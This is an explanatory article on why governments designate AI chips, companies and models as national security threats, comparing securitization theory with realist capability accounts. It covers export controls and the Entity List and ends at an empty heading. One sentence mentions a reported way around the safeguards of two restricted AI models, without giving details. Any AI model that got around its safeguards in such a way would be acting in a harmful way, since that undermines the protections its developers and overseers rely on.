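# How governments come to treat AI systems and chips as security threats

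## What an official security designation is

A security designation is an official act that subjects a product, company or technology to special legal treatment on national security grounds. Governments have long designated weapons and nuclear equipment in this way. Since about 2019 they have also designated computer chips used for artificial intelligence (AI), companies that build AI systems and, in 2026, individual AI models. Many of the best-known cases come from the United States and concern China, which has responded with its own designations. Scholars disagree about why governments make these designations. Some emphasize how officials present a technology and who accepts that presentation, while others emphasize what the technology can do and which states have it.

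### Chips, models and weights

A chip is a small piece of silicon with circuits etched into its surface. An AI chip performs an enormous number of simple multiplications at once, which make up most of the work of building and running an AI system. People in the field call the supply of this processing power "compute". A few companies provide most of it. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* attributes 67 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 to the US company Nvidia, 18 percent to Google and 11 percent to Amazon.

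A model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, known as weights or parameters. Developers train it by feeding it huge amounts of text or images and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. Training the largest models takes thousands of chips and weeks or months. The trained weights encode the model's abilities and are stored as a large file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish the file, in which case the model is called open-weight, while others keep it on their own servers and sell access over the internet.

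Export law developed around things that cross borders. Chips can be shipped and model weights can be sent electronically, but a foreign customer who rents time on a distant chip receives neither. US officials decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). They did not narrow that position until November 2026. Yet giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, even though nothing crosses a border. Lawyers call this a "deemed export".

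Chips and AI models are dual-use technologies, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The US Commerce Department justified its October 2022 chip controls by saying that the Chinese military had used supercomputers to "improve calculations in weapons design and testing", including for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles (quoted in Kot, 2025, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*). The overlap is even closer with models, since people use the same skill to find software flaws whether they want to repair them or break in. In June 2026, the US government restricted foreign access to two models from the American company Anthropic after concluding that their cyber abilities, together with a reported way around their safeguards, could pose a security risk.

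Even advanced weapons can use old chips. Bradford, Li and Waxman, in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* (2025), observe that the latest iPhone might use "three-nanometre" chips (the number labels a manufacturing generation, and smaller is newer), while the latest US stealth fighter still relies on ninety-nanometre chips from about twenty years ago. So the military case for controlling the newest chips rests mostly on what large clusters of them can compute, and much less on the electronics inside existing weapons.

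### Where talk ends and a designation begins

An official security designation changes someone's legal position. Officials call many things threats without making such a change. On June 8, 2026, the US Department of Defense added Alibaba, Baidu and other companies to its list of Chinese military companies. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that it was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened "firm and forceful countermeasures", but this statement did not change what Chinese exporters could ship. On June 22 the ministry issued a designation that prohibited exports of dual-use items to ten named US companies and ordered exporters to suspend any shipments under way. Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* (2026) reproduces the announcement in English.

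Speeches and strategies are central to securitization theory, and they may help lead to a legal act. But many never do, so an account of designations has to explain the legal act as well as the speeches and strategies.

The line between a designation and an accusation is not always clear. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) describes the Pentagon's list as initially a "name and shame" tool that mainly affected reputations. Congress later attached penalties to the list, so a company can now face legal consequences from a label that carried almost none when the Pentagon first applied it.

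### The instruments

The broadest US instrument is the control list. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of dual-use items and describes each by its technical properties. Anyone who wants to send a listed item to a covered destination needs a licence from BIS first. For AI chips the main property is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

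BIS uses whichever bit length gives the highest score. Nvidia's H100 chip, announced in 2022, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800 TPP. In October 2023 BIS made a score of 4,800 enough by itself to put a chip on the list. The November 2026 rule applies the same unit to data centres. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre supplying more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. About 760 H100s provide 12 million TPP.

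A threshold of this kind does not name any company, but ownership still matters. Since November 2023, BIS has required licences for sales of advanced chips to firms with a headquarters or parent company in China, even if the firm itself is in another country (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*).

The Entity List, by contrast, names specific parties, none of which are US persons. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016) date it to February 1997, when officials worried about goods reaching programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing have since widened to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. An exporter needs a licence to send a listed party the items specified in its entry, which for many parties means everything under US export jurisdiction. BIS most commonly presumes that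 it will deny the application. The list does not stop Americans from buying from these parties.

The standard of proof is modest. Officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", in BIS's wording, that a party has taken part in such activities or poses a significant risk of doing so. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury makes the decision. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, it adds a name by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list even if all the others want to remove it.

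BIS can also act without publishing anything, by sending one company an is-informed letter saying that certain exports now need a licence. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024) compares it with milder letters that ask a company to check a suspicious customer or turn down an order. A company that ignores these requests may find that it counts against them later, but ignoring an is-informed letter is itself a violation, with administrative or criminal penalties, as Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Warns of Export Diversion Risks* notes.

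These letters can cover items that are not on any control list, and they can bind one firm but not its competitor, a complaint that a trade lawyer makes in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). BIS can also issue them quickly, and it sent them to chip companies in 2022 before it issued the October rule. In May 2025 it used them to restrict sales to China of chip design software and some chemicals and machinery, according to press reports relayed in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Halting Many China-Related Exports With More to Come, Sources Say* (2025).

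The Pentagon keeps a list of Chinese military companies, often called the 1260H list after the section of the 2021 defence act that requires it. The list restricts the government's own spending. Since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon may not sign or renew contracts with listed companies or companies they control. From June 30, 2027, it also may not buy goods or services that include a listed company's products from other sellers, although Congress made an exception for components. A listing does not by itself block exports or freeze assets.

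These listings are based on companies' ties to the Chinese state and have little to do with any particular technology. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) lists Alibaba and Baidu because both are indirectly affiliated with the commission that supervises China's state-owned companies and affiliated with the industry ministry. For several smaller firms, the notice cites the title of "Little Giant" as evidence of state help for military-industrial goals.

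Other procurement exclusions name the supplier directly. In 2018, Congress barred US agencies from buying telecommunications equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. US law also lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from contracts for sensitive systems because of supply-chain risk, the risk that someone may sabotage or manipulate an information product the government uses. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026. The Entity List was not an option because Anthropic is American. On June 22, 2026, China's Ministry of Finance told government buyers to stop purchasing the products of 46 US companies. It exempted goods from US-invested enterprises in China. Geopolitechs judges the direct economic effect small, because most of the 46 are defence firms that sold little to the Chinese government.

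A ban that applies only to government devices is narrower still. In February 2025, Australia's Department of Home Affairs ordered government bodies to remove the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, from their systems and devices. Private citizens could still use DeepSeek's products.

China also uses cybersecurity reviews, which its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, oversees. The reviews cover products that operators of critical infrastructure, such as telecommunications and power networks, want to buy. In May 2023 the regulator announced that the US memory-chip maker Micron had failed a review and told those operators to stop buying from the company. The regulator gave no technical details.

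### Four things to explain

An explanation of designations must account for when officials impose them, whom they target, how far they reach, and why officials sometimes withdraw them. The legal criteria only partly settle each of these questions.

On February 13, 2026, the US government posted a new 1260H list that included Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, then took it down the same day. The Washington Examiner's *Government withdraws published annual list of companies with Chinese military ties* (2026) found no explanation beyond a note that an agency had requested the withdrawal. The Pentagon published a very similar list on June 8. Alibaba's ties to two state bodies may justify its listing, but they do not explain why the government withdrew the listing in February and kept it in June. WilmerHale notes that the June list came a few weeks after a summit between Presidents Trump and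 Xi in Beijing. Officials may have held the list back for the sake of the summit, though this is a guess based on the dates.

The choice of target raises a similar problem. Two Chinese memory-chip makers, CXMT and YMTC, seemed to have been dropped from the February version of the list but were on it in June. When BIS writes to one exporter but not to its rival, the danger of a product cannot fully explain the choice, since both may sell the same product.

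A single rule can treat companies and countries differently. BIS's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exempts the recommender systems of online shops and social media companies because BIS does not think they pose the same threat. It adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts US-headquartered companies there if exporters meet reporting requirements. Some of these distinctions reflect judgements about danger. The exemption for American companies may do so too, if officials trust them more, but it also suits American business.

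Withdrawal is the hardest of the four to explain if danger alone drives designation, because officials often withdraw designations while the supposed danger remains. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost worldwide and for the weights of the most powerful closed models. As Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) recounts, BIS announced on May 13, 2025 that it would rescind the rule, never enforced it, and formally removed it only in November 2026.

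In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to foreign firms that listed companies own by half or more. It suspended that rule in November 2025 for a year, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to January 10, 2027. On the day that extension took effect, China's Ministry of Commerce said it would extend by two months the suspension of its own April 2025 controls on 16 US entities. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that the ministry did this to carry out the consensus of the latest trade talks. The ministry did not suggest that the 16 had become less dangerous. Other removals happen for legal reasons. The Pentagon dropped ten companies from its list in June 2026 because it found that they did not operate in the United States, which the statute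 requires for listing.

### Selected designations, 2019 to 2026

- **May 2019:** The US Commerce Department adds Huawei to the Entity List.
- **October 2022:** The Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- **May 2023:** China's internet regulator tells operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron.
- **February 2025:** Australia bans DeepSeek's products from government systems and devices.
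- **March 2026:** The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk.
- **June 8, 2026:** The Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to its list of Chinese military companies.
- **June 2026:** The US government restricts foreign access to Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- **June 22, 2026:** China bars dual-use exports to ten US companies and government purchases from 46.
- **November 19, 2026:** The Commerce Department's licence rule for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies takes effect.

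## The account that stresses official framing

The framing account traces a technology's designation as a security threat to what officials said about it and to the people who accepted those claims. It draws mainly on securitization theory, which Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and others in Copenhagen began to develop in the late 1980s. Other scholars later called them the Copenhagen School. The standard statement is Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's *Security* (1998), but the theory's central idea comes from Wæver's earlier attempts to understand Cold War Europe.

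### Security as a speech act

Philosophers use the term "speech act" for an utterance that itself changes a situation, such as making a promise or naming a ship. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver argued that officials perform a speech act when they call a development a security problem, because by doing so they claim a special right to use any means needed to stop it. He concluded that "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so".

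Wæver drew his model from Eastern Europe, where communist governments regarded almost any contact between their societies and the West as a possible threat to the regime and could respond with force. Advocates of détente in West Germany, such as Willy Brandt, reasoned that removing some of the threats would also remove some of the excuses for repression. Wæver calls this desecuritization, the return of an issue from emergency treatment to ordinary politics, and he generally prefers it. He was sceptical of labelling environmental damage a security issue to win attention for it, because the label also brings in the state and the habit of looking for an enemy, neither of which is much help against pollution.

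Wæver bases the special right on survival, borrowing the reasoning from Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war. Once a war has begun, each side has to put victory ahead of its other goals, because the loser will not get to pursue them. A danger that could end a state's existence as a sovereign unit has the same priority in peacetime. The danger need not be military, so officials can apply this reasoning to an economy or a computer chip.

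### From the claim to the measure

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde turned this idea into a sequence that a researcher can look for. An actor with some authority says that something threatens the survival of a valued object, which they call the referent object. This is usually a state but can be a nation or a religion. The actor also says that ordinary procedures are not enough and asks for exceptional measures. So far, this is only a securitizing move. Securitization happens "only if and when the audience accepts it as such", after which officials can decide faster, keep more secret and break rules that would normally bind them.

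The October 2022 chip controls partly fit this sequence. The US Commerce Department was the actor, US national security was the referent object, and the danger was China's use of supercomputers to design weapons. But better Chinese missiles fall short of threatening the country's survival, and the department used export powers it already had. The legal test for the Entity List is looser still, since a conflict with US foreign policy interests is enough. A strict reader of the theory could conclude that many designations involve no securitization. Most people who apply the theory to technology read it more loosely and count any claim of serious danger that wins special treatment as securitization.

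Whether a move succeeds depends partly on the form of the claim, which needs an existential threat and a point of no return. The speaker's position also matters, because listeners give more weight to a defence minister than to a blogger. So do what *Security* calls conditions historically associated with the threat. It is easier to raise alarm about tanks on a border than about a danger with no history. *Security* counts a move as successful if the claim wins enough support to make emergency measures possible, even if the audience has not approved a particular one.

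*WMD, WMD, WMD* uses terms from the philosopher J. L. Austin to set out an ambiguity here. Austin distinguished what people do in saying something, such as promising, from what they achieve by saying it, such as convincing. Wæver's original idea is of the first kind, whereas a claim followed by an audience's acceptance looks like the second. The distinction is useful for understanding designations. When the Commerce Department publishes a new entry on the Entity List, the publication itself creates the licence requirement, whether or not it convinces anyone. The arguments that led officials to publish the entry are attempts at persuasion, and anyone using the framing account has to study those arguments.

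The theory leaves open whether the threat is real. Its argument is that many real dangers never receive security treatment, while some doubtful ones do, so the reality of a danger cannot be what makes it a security issue. Wæver adds that nobody has found a way to define a people's "objective interests" independently of what its leaders and institutions say. A researcher who began by separating true threats from false ones would be taking a side in the dispute under study.

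### Audiences and circumstances

Wæver's early version gives elites nearly all the power. In 2005, the political scientist Thierry Balzacq shifted the emphasis to their audience, arguing that speakers succeed when they tune their claims to its experience, needs and interests. In the Copenhagen version, a successful security claim changes the situation in which people act. Balzacq thinks the situation also determines who can make a credible claim and how others will hear it.

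Audiences also differ in the kind of support they can give. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *'Securitization' revisited*, distinguish moral support from a formal mandate, such as a vote in a legislature. Their example, taken from work by Paul Roe, is Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair, then prime minister, failed to win over the public but won the vote in Parliament, which was enough for him to go ahead. They call the group whose consent lets officials act the "enabling audience".

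For an addition to the Entity List, that group may be only the few officials who vote on the committee, and a study that looked only at speeches and newspapers would miss them. Mark Salter distinguishes popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own standards for a good argument. An export official will probably talk about chip performance when trying to convince engineers in another department, and about China in front of Congress.

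The theory developed around European cases, and critics long complained that it assumed a democracy. Juha Vuori applied it to the Chinese Communist Party's campaign against the spiritual movement Falun Gong and concluded that authoritarian leaders also use security claims to protect their legitimacy. Jinghan Zeng has since used the theory to study China's AI policy.

### Cyber security and the authority of experts

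The closest precedent for AI is computer security. In 1998 Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde mentioned the Pentagon's warnings about hackers as an attempt at securitization that mattered little because it had no "cascading effects on other security issues". Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009), in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, thought this judgement was out of date, citing a presidential commission on critical infrastructure in 1996, a national strategy in 2003 and a NATO-backed cyber defence centre in Estonia in 2008.

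Hansen and Nissenbaum begin their history with computer scientists, who used "security" to mean keeping data and systems safe from intrusion, error and failure. Most of this work was about writing programs with fewer bugs. A 1991 report from a US scientific board brought in the language of national defence, warning that a future terrorist might "do more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb". Hansen and Nissenbaum describe cyber security as computer security plus securitization. Nobody would ask for emergency powers to protect a network for its own sake, so officials connected the network to things people already wanted to defend, such as the economy and the state.

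Hansen and Nissenbaum found three patterns in talk about cyber security. In the first, hypersecuritization, speakers describe one failure setting off another until power, banking and defence all collapse. No such disaster had happened when they wrote, so the warnings were easy to dismiss as exaggeration, but the scale of the predicted damage made them frightening to ignore. In the second, speakers appeal to everyday experience, such as card fraud and computer viruses, which makes the larger disaster easier to believe and portrays careless users as part of the danger. In the third, technification, speakers present an issue as one that only experts can settle and that is therefore politically neutral.

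Technification is probably the most useful of these ideas for AI. US officials chose both the unit for measuring chip performance and the threshold of 4,800, and they could have chosen differently. But the threshold looks like an engineering fact, and engineers can measure whether a chip exceeds it. Once the number is in a regulation, anyone who wants to question it needs technical knowledge that most legislators and judges lack. Experts can then supply much of the acceptance that the theory expects from a wider audience. This does not make the threshold wrong, but a researcher looking for dramatic speeches could overlook the part of the process that mattered most.

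### Threat, risk and humanity

Officials often discuss a danger without naming an enemy or predicting the end of the state. Olaf Corry's *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012), on the politics of climate change, separates talk of threats from talk of risks. Threats have a direct cause and call for defence, while risks are conditions that might lead to harm and call for precaution. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies a version of this distinction to AI, adapted from work on climate policy by Mark Rhinard and colleagues. Threat-based talk justifies exceptional measures, including secrecy, in the name of survival. Risk-based talk justifies safety margins and better oversight. When an issue is treated as ordinary politics, people weigh it against other things they want.

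The same AI model can prompt different policies depending on how officials describe it. If an official describes a model that is good at biology as a threat, saying that a hostile state will use it to build a weapon, the natural response is to keep the model out of that state's hands. If the official instead says that such models make accidents and misuse more likely, the natural response is to require testing.

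Researchers disagree about whether risk-based talk is securitization at all, and this affects how they classify cyber security. Myriam Dunn Cavelty considered the United States a case of failed securitization because the government had responded to dire warnings with ordinary risk management. Hansen and Nissenbaum studied much the same history and concluded that securitization had succeeded, because the government had created new institutions. They agree with Dunn Cavelty on most of the facts but disagree about what counts as an exceptional measure, so researchers using the theory can reach opposite conclusions about the same case.

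The referent object can also be larger than a state. Buzan and Wæver used the term macrosecuritization for claims that a global danger should organize many smaller security concerns beneath it. One clear example involving AI, with humanity as the referent object, is a one-sentence statement published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a US research organization. The center wrote that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared the problem to pandemics and nuclear war.

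Claims that humanity as a whole is under threat have rarely moved governments to act. Nathan Sears studied earlier attempts and concluded that they failed mainly because rivalry led the great powers to put their own power and security first. Buzan and Wæver suggest that states and civilizations last as referent objects, the things to be protected, because each has a rival that reinforces its identity, while humanity has none. Humanity also has no government to designate threats on its behalf. People who worry about extinction therefore have to persuade particular states, which will usually write the resulting rules in terms of their own security.

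Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that this may sometimes have good results. A government that makes AI companies guard their model weights against Chinese spies also makes it harder for terrorists to steal them. States gave up their biological weapons programmes for national reasons before negotiating a treaty. But a government that mainly wants to win a race may take fewer precautions, and in an extreme case it might attack a rival's data centres before the rival can pull ahead. They conclude that the choice of referent object matters less than how officials describe the danger and which measures they adopt.

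### Objections and replies

Critics complain most about the audience. Under the theory, the audience must accept a claim, but it is largely unspecified who belongs to the audience or how anyone would know that it had accepted. Wæver himself has conceded that the term needs "a better definition and probably differentiation". It is also unclear whether the audience must agree that there is a threat, agree to the proposed response, or both. Nicole Jackson suggested treating a change of policy as the sign of acceptance. That is practical, but it makes explanations of designations circular, because the designation becomes the evidence for the acceptance that is supposed to explain it.

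The best reply is to identify the enabling audience and find separate evidence that it consented, such as a vote, a court ruling or committee minutes. This works when a legislature has to approve the measure, but it works badly for is-informed letters, which are usually private. The audience for such a letter is either a few colleagues inside the government or nobody, in which case the original theory does not apply. Some researchers have responded by studying the daily routines of security officials instead of audiences, an approach often called the Paris School.

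A second complaint is that the theory neglects material facts. If Chinese laboratories can use a chip to design better warheads, it seems odd to explain a ban on that chip by studying speeches. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka reply that the theory is agnostic about such facts. They argue that features of the world can help to explain why a community believes in a threat, but that evidence alone never settles the matter, because people also judge it by their interests and needs. This answers the charge that the theory treats all threats as inventions, but it does not show how much of a given decision came from the facts and how much from the framing, which someone comparing explanations wants to know.

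Support for the causal claims is limited. In *Securitisation and the Construction of Security*, McDonald (2008) objects that securitization theory concentrates on what dominant actors say and the moment when they intervene, which leaves out the earlier developments that made the intervention possible. In *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, Stritzel (2007) complains that researchers have applied the theory in contradictory ways. Researchers also tend to pick cases in which an attempt to frame something as a security threat succeeded. These cases alone cannot show why the attempts succeeded, because failed attempts may have used the same kind of language.

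Supporters reply in two ways. Some accept the criticism and want better causal research. They recommend process tracing, in which a researcher reconstructs a decision step by step to find out what led to it. This would make the theory better at explaining designations but also more complicated, because each case would bring in more factors. Others think the critics have misunderstood the theory's purpose. Vuori defends the original speech act reading and argues that it can take account of context without having to map social causes. On that reading, researchers use the theory to show what officials do when they invoke security and to hold them responsible for it. That aim is reasonable, but it differs from the aim of the capability account, which is to explain why a government restricted one chip and not another.

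### Twenty-five American texts on AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied which kind of security talk Americans use about AI. They gathered 25 documents and statements from US government bodies, technical and scientific organizations or experts, and the press (CNN and the *New York Times*). They found the government texts by searching departmental websites for documents that discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. They say they deliberately kept texts with mixed or contrary views.

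They then marked passages with 30 codes (labels such as "risk" or "adversary"), taking the first set from securitization theory and adding the rest after an initial reading. They used software to count how often each code appeared and how often two codes appeared together. They treated urgent language and talk of threats as signs of threat-based securitization, and mentions of underlying causes, everyday dangers and conventional regulation as signs of the risk-based kind.

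"Security" was the most common code, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Threat" had 383 and "adversary" 255. The pairings say more about how the texts use these ideas:

| Code | Total uses | With "risk" | With "threat" | With "adversary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 1,367 | 145 | 90 | 25 |
| Control | 659 | 106 | 14 | 13 |
| Militarization | 575 | 27 | 11 | 18 |
| Regulation | 457 | 66 | 7 | 1 |
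| Protection | 388 | 27 | 20 | 5 |
| Impact | 293 | 45 | 4 | 9 |

The code "risk" is about three times as common as "threat" in the whole collection, but "regulation" appears with "risk" more than nine times as often as with "threat". "Regulation" almost never appears with "adversary", while "militarization" does so 18 times. This supports the idea that Americans talk about AI as a danger in two ways, one tied to rules and the other to enemies. The numbers are small, though, and "militarization" appears with "risk" more often than with "threat", so the two vocabularies overlap a good deal.

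The contrast is sharper between individual documents. In President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, "risk" made up 42.24 percent of all the codes applied and "regulation" 20.32 percent, while "militarization" made up only 1.60 percent. The 2019 report of the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress, had nearly the opposite emphasis, with "militarization" at 10.67 percent, "adversary" at 5.5 percent and "regulation" at 3.34 percent. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also count 696 references to China in that report. In a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, "militarization" reached 43.7 percent. Two of the 25 texts, including a 2024 State Department text on AI and sustainable development, contained no security talk of either kind.

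Most of the technical and scientific texts were written on behalf of humanity. Among the exceptions was a long 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who has since founded an AI investment firm, which cast the United States as the defender of the "free world" against China. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, issued statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice that warned of catastrophe but asked for international governance. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells therefore class these statements as risk-based, but they class the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about extinction as threat-based.

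Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the differences in how government bodies talk about AI mainly to their missions, since defence and security bodies look for adversaries while civilian departments look for things to regulate. They also consider the president's politics, because most of the threat-based documents date from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They call this inconclusive, and note that a 2020 Trump order on the government's own use of AI leaned towards the risk framing. There are too few documents to separate the two explanations. The security commission and the research service both wrote under Trump, and the commission, whose subject was national security, was always likely to discuss the military.

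The study is much better evidence of how officials talk about AI than of how they come to designate it a security threat. The search favoured government documents that already connected AI with security or danger, which partly explains the high count for "security". The researchers do not report checking whether a second person would have applied the codes in the same way. Most importantly, they did not compare AI with technologies that governments left alone. Officials may well use just as much threat language about products they never restrict, in which case the language could not explain the restrictions. The researchers also did not test whether changes in language came before changes in policy.

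The Commerce Department introduced the 4,800 threshold for chip exports in the same month that Biden signed his executive order on AI. A reader who knew only the order's calm, regulatory language would not have predicted the threshold. There are at least two possible explanations, and a count of codes cannot decide between them. The administration may have talked about risk at home and threats abroad, which could fit the framing account. Or the export rule may have followed from what the chips could do and who wanted them, regardless of how the White House talked about AI in general.

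The order also did less than its security language might suggest. It required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on their training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that aviation and drug companies face similar requirements without any talk of national security. They would like governments to manage AI risks through ordinary regulation too, and to keep emergency treatment for rare cases.

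### The case for the framing account

Supporters of the framing account argue that a danger does not determine who should deal with it. A model that can find software flaws could be a matter for the police, a product regulator, the companies that write the software or the armed forces. Each would ask different questions and use different powers. When officials call the model a national security threat, they choose among these options, usually in favour of the executive and of secrecy. Facts about the model limit what officials can plausibly say but still allow several choices.

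The best evidence comes from cases in which the danger stayed roughly the same but governments treated it differently, as with avian flu. Melissa Curley and Jonathan Herington compared Vietnam, where the government successfully presented the disease as a security threat, with Indonesia, where the leadership in Jakarta kept trying to do the same and failing. Vietnam's centralized state could deliver a single message with little resistance, while Indonesia had handed much of its administration to local authorities. Neither the virus nor speech alone can explain the difference, so the case favours Balzacq's version of the theory over Wæver's first one.

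Johan Eriksson asked why Sweden began to treat information technology as a security problem only in the late 1990s, when experts had known about its weaknesses from the beginning. He found that officials had borrowed the idea from the United States. The danger had also grown by then, because far more of society depended on computers, as a supporter of the capability account would stress. A supporter of the framing account would reply that this dependence gave Sweden a reason to act, but that it could have acted without treating computers as a matter of national defence.

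Wæver's own example of a failed security claim is the collapse of communist rule in 1989. The Eastern European regimes had lacked legitimacy for decades and had survived earlier crises by replacing a leader and calling for order. This time nobody in the ruling circle wanted to call for order. Moscow was also no longer willing to send troops, but Wæver emphasizes the elites' loss of belief in their own claims. He had written earlier that year that a security claim can always fail, but he admits that the collapse still surprised him.

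Wæver argues that a security claim is political because it can fail. Officials who invoke security risk their authority, and others can reject the claim. He complains that even critics of security policy usually argue about what the threat is or whom to protect, instead of asking whether the issue should be a security matter.

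## The account that stresses capability and rivalry between states

The capability account starts from how much harm a technology could do in a rival's hands, a question that securitization theory sets aside. On this view, officials restrict a chip because they judge that it would make a competitor stronger, and their speeches mostly follow from that judgement. Most versions of the account come from realism, a school of international relations theory that explains states' actions by the competition between them.

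### Why states watch what their rivals can do

Realists start from anarchy, by which they mean the absence of any authority above states. A company can sue a supplier that breaks a contract, but a government has no comparable court to turn to when a neighbour breaks a treaty. It also cannot be certain what the neighbour wants. Even justified trust may not last, because leaders "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path" (Jervis, 1978, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*). A cautious government therefore gives more weight to what a rival could do than to what it promises. Capabilities such as missiles and computers are also easier to measure than intentions, and they usually change more slowly.

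Jervis illustrates the problem with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. Hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. All of them would rather share the stag, but each may go after the rabbit for fear that someone else will go first. For states, sharing the stag corresponds to mutual disarmament, and the worst outcome is to be unarmed while others are armed. Fear of that outcome can produce an arms race that nobody wanted.

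A British army memo of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan follows much the same reasoning. If Britain built a line and Russia did not, Britain would gain a defensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted its money. If only Russia built, Britain would be "much worse off". The memo recommended building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, which strongly biased the analysis. Someone deciding whether to sell AI chips to a rival can easily make the same omission, because a lead in computing power is an advantage if the rival holds back and a protection if it does not.

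### Three versions of the argument

Realists disagree about how much power a state needs to be safe. Offensive realists, the best known of whom is John Mearsheimer, say it needs as much as it can get. In Kot's summary of their reasoning, a state's main aim is to survive, and its surest protection is to be strong enough to deter or defeat any challenger. Only one state can dominate, so the great powers' goals conflict even if they all want only to survive. AI fits this view well because it may add to both military and economic strength. An offensive realist would expect the United States to deny China the best AI chips regardless of which party held power in Washington or how mildly China behaved.

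*The innovation imperative* (Kennedy and Lim 2018) applies a related argument to a leading state and a rising one. As Kot describes it, a rising power must innovate to keep growing. The leading state sees this as a threat to its security and to the international order it prefers, so it is likely to cut off the rising power's supply of the relevant technology. Manoj Joshi, writing for India's Observer Research Foundation, says that China became a manufacturing power by absorbing and improving imported technologies, which helps to explain why a leading state might expect denial to work. This hegemonic version makes a narrower prediction than offensive realism does, namely that controls will concentrate on the technologies that drive growth and will tighten as the challenger catches up.

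Defensive realists think that a state can seek too much power for its own good, because others will arm or join forces against it. Their central idea is the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, Britain saw an offensive weapon aimed at itself. Jervis calls this view half correct. The German fleet was meant for use against Britain, but the British often overlooked that German colonies and trade were already at the mercy of the British navy.

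The dilemma is milder when defending is easier than attacking and when outsiders can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. It is also milder for states that could survive a rival's cheating. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor to reveal itself, while Austria, with strong powers all around it, had to react early. Americans later argued over the hydrogen bomb along similar lines. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought one would make catastrophe "all but certain".

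The debate about AI chips includes a similar disagreement over how long a lead in AI would last. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a belief among strategic planners that the first country to build artificial general intelligence will dominate for a hundred years. Anyone who believes this has reason to support severe controls on chips, because a country that came second would stay behind for a century. Someone who expects the second country to catch up within a year or two has less reason to support them.

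The three versions often predict the same policy, so it is hard to choose between them. After the October 2022 chip controls, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said the aim was to weaken China's military capacity and that the United States was "not seeking a decoupling from China". An analyst whom Kot quotes thought the controls would "openly block China's path to become an advanced economic peer". The analyst's explanation fits the hegemonic version. Raimondo's fits defensive realism, but a government with hegemonic motives would also have reason to describe its aims as defensive.

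A government's exemptions may be better evidence of its motives than its statements are. The recommender systems that BIS exempted from its November 2026 rule are worth a great deal to Chinese companies but have little military use. A government that mainly wanted to hold back China's economy would have had less reason to exempt them, although the exemption also helps the companies that rent out computing power.

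Kot objects that offensive realism and the hegemonic version neglect how each side reacts to the other. China probably considered US intentions when it pursued technological self-reliance, and Washington considered China when it formed its AI policy. Defensive realism includes these reactions in its explanation. It also leaves room for agreements, since two states that want only safety share some interests.

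### Which technologies count as strategic

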